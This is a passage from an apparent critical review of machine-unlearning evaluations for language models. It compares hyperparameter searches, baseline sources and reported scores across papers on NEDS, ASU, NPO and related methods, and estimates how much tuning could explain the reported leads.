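Dahal and colleagues report both the range of learning rates they tried and the ones they chose, so this step takes a minute. They tried four learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$ for five methods on two models. They chose the highest rate in six of the ten cases, including gradient ascent and NPO on both models and their own method, NEDS, on Llama-3-8B. NEDS adds training on neighbouring facts to NPO's loss.

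The scores indicate which of these cases matter. The table gives the results for direct questions.

| Model and method | Forgetting | Locality | Harmonic mean | Chosen rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before unlearning | 0.074 | 0.728 | 0.13 | – |
| Llama, NPO | 0.635 | 0.938 | 0.76 | highest |
| Llama, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.82 | highest |
| Mistral, before unlearning | 0.253 | 0.653 | 0.36 | – |
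| Mistral, gradient ascent | 0.985 | 0.834 | 0.90 | highest |
| Mistral, NEDS | 1.000 | 0.839 | 0.91 | second lowest |

NPO on Llama has the same problem as KL Min in the comparison by Chew and colleagues. At the highest learning rate allowed, it had achieved only two thirds of the possible forgetting and had lost no locality. A higher rate would probably have made it forget more, and it could have lost a good deal of locality before falling behind NEDS. Extending the range for NEDS would matter less, because it could not improve further on forgetting. One more run of NPO at $3 \times 10^{-4}$ would show whether NEDS's lead of 0.06 is real.

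On Mistral-7B, plain gradient ascent almost ties with NEDS on direct and locality questions. They differ by about three of the 180 direct questions and less than one of the 122 locality questions. On questions that chain several facts, though, NEDS scores 0.999 and gradient ascent 0.778. The Mistral results therefore support the claim that NEDS is better at removing what a model can infer, but not that it is better at removing the fact itself.

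### Where the baseline numbers come from

A baseline copied from another paper keeps that paper's tuning, code and sometimes its model. In an appendix, Dahal and colleagues compare NEDS with other methods on RWKU, a benchmark of real public figures, and describe the table as taken from the original study, so only the NEDS row can be new. Copying the other rows saves compute, but the comparison then also reflects every difference between the two teams' set-ups.

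The same appendix shows why the training data also need checking. For RWKU, the team built the NEDS retain set entirely from the benchmark's utility tests, including those for factual accuracy and fluency. The results table includes scores for both, and the team doesn't mention removing the training examples before testing. NEDS comes third on both, so any overlap didn't give it first place.

Another quick check is to find the same method in two tables and compare its scores. In the main results on Llama-3-8B, NEDS has a forgetting score of 1.000 and a locality of 0.698. In a later experiment on the same model, Dahal and colleagues replace some of the neighbouring facts with random ones. There, the version with no replacements has a forgetting score of 0.062 and a locality of 0.882. The model's forgetting score before unlearning was 0.074, so in the second table NEDS forgot nothing. Different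 settings or a different scale might explain the discrepancy, but Dahal and colleagues report neither. Until they do, the second experiment can't show that NEDS still works when some neighbouring facts are random.

Readers can learn even more by comparing the same baseline across papers. Li and colleagues and Zare Zade and colleagues both report results on MUSE's news data. Their models' scores before unlearning match to one decimal place, and both teams used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a batch size of 32 and ten epochs.

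| Method | Reported by | Forgotten text reproduced | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | both | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| GradDiff | Zare Zade and colleagues | 3.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| GradDiff | Li and colleagues | 32.5 | 34.8 | 46.0 |
| NPO with retain training | Zare Zade and colleagues | 33.7 | 54.3 | 50.5 |
| NPO with retain training | Li and colleagues | 29.1 | 32.9 | 46.5 |
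| ASU with a KL retain term | Zare Zade and colleagues | 8.8 | 46.8 | 52.2 |

GradDiff destroys the model in one paper and leaves it usable in the other, most likely because Li and colleagues tuned the retain weight and chose among ten checkpoints, while Zare Zade and colleagues describe no search for the baselines on this benchmark.

In the ASU paper's own table, ASU beats NPO on all three measures. Compared with the other team's NPO, ASU reproduces much less of the forgotten text and keeps more of the wanted knowledge, but it answers considerably more of the questions about the forgotten articles. Which method is better then depends on whether the user worries more about copied text or about retained facts.

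A reader can also check whether any methods are missing from a table. Li and colleagues leave NPO out of their table for the Harry Potter books, although its results were among the closest to their own method's on TOFU and the news data. The omission may have an innocent explanation, such as a failed run.

### The protocols side by side

The table below covers the four papers whose protocols are new here. The last column includes both gaps and good practice.

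| Paper | What guided the choice | Settings per method | Stopping rule | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Forgetting and utility, the same score as the TOFU headline | 7 to 21 for the ranked baselines; 25 each for BS-T and BS-S | Ten epochs on TOFU; one of ten checkpoints on MUSE | Full grids for every method; no retain weight listed for BS-T and BS-S |
| Zare Zade and colleagues | Likelihood of forget-set answers, then an undefined "best" temperature | Published settings on TOFU; six per baseline for real people; unknown for ASU | Five epochs on TOFU; three or five for the baselines on real people; ten on MUSE | Full temperature sweep for one task; no account of how they chose the forget weight |
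| Dahal and colleagues | Forgetting and locality, with no separate validation split described | Four learning rates for each method trained by gradient descent or ascent | Three epochs | Ranges and chosen rates; not which question types guided the choice |
| Maharjan and Liu | Most erasure with perplexity below 100, then a different test | A grid of learning rates and epochs | Chosen together with the learning rate | Grid results in an appendix |

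None of the teams discloses everything, and they leave out different details. A reader who checked only for a validation split would rate the first and third papers about the same and miss the unequal grids in one and the narrow range in the other.

### Working one lead through

We can do a full calculation for ASU's results on TOFU's ten-author forget set because Zare Zade and colleagues published the temperature sweep. Their main score averages a utility score and a forgetting score. On Llama-2-7B, the better version of ASU scores 76.01, which is 3.45 points above the best baseline, ME, at 72.56. ME trains the model towards uniform guessing on the forget set.

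ASU's search over six temperatures gave average scores between 73.45 and 76.37, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. The best of six draws from a normal distribution is expected to be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, so picking the best temperature would gain about 1.4 points. ASU still leads ME by two points after subtracting that gain, and even its worst temperature beats ME by 0.9 points, so the choice of temperature can't explain the lead. The choice of forget weight might explain part of it, but nobody outside the team can estimate how much.

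**ME ran only at its published setting.** If the team had tried six settings for ME, the expected gain from picking the best one would have closed the gap only if the scores had a standard deviation of at least $3.45/1.27 \approx 2.7$ points, or 1.7 points with 27 settings. ASU's scores varied less than that across temperatures, but the team had already excluded temperatures that produced gibberish, and a first search usually includes worse settings.

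ME also seems sensitive to experimental conditions. At the same setting, its average drops from 72.6 to 59.7 when the forget set grows from ten authors to twenty, and the team used three different weights for it across its experiments. A spread of two or three points is plausible. But the published setting may already be close to the best one for this benchmark, in which case a search would bring little improvement.

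On the second model, Llama-3.1-8B, ASU scores 72.87 and ME 72.65, a lead of 0.22. If ME's score varies across settings as much as ASU's did across temperatures, trying two settings and keeping the better one would raise ME's score by an expected 0.6. Chance differences in answers to the test questions could also produce this lead. It corresponds to 0.44 points of the forgetting score, which is a harmonic mean of five measures. When the five are about equal, a change in one moves the mean by a fifth as much, so a difference of 2.2 points in a single measure, or four or five answers out of 200, is enough.

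With ten authors, ASU beats ME at ME's published setting on one model and ties with it on the other. The results don't show that ASU would beat a tuned ME. The twenty-author results are stronger, because ASU leads the best baseline by 8.5 points on Llama-2 and 5.2 on Llama-3.1. That baseline trains the model to say it doesn't know while preserving its normal answers to other questions. For a search of six settings to close those gaps, the baseline's scores would need a standard deviation across settings of 6.7 points on Llama-2 and 4.1 on Llama-3.1, which is possible but much less likely. The team already searched six settings for its baselines in the experiments on real people. Running the same search on TOFU would measure the effect of tuning, which is only estimated here.
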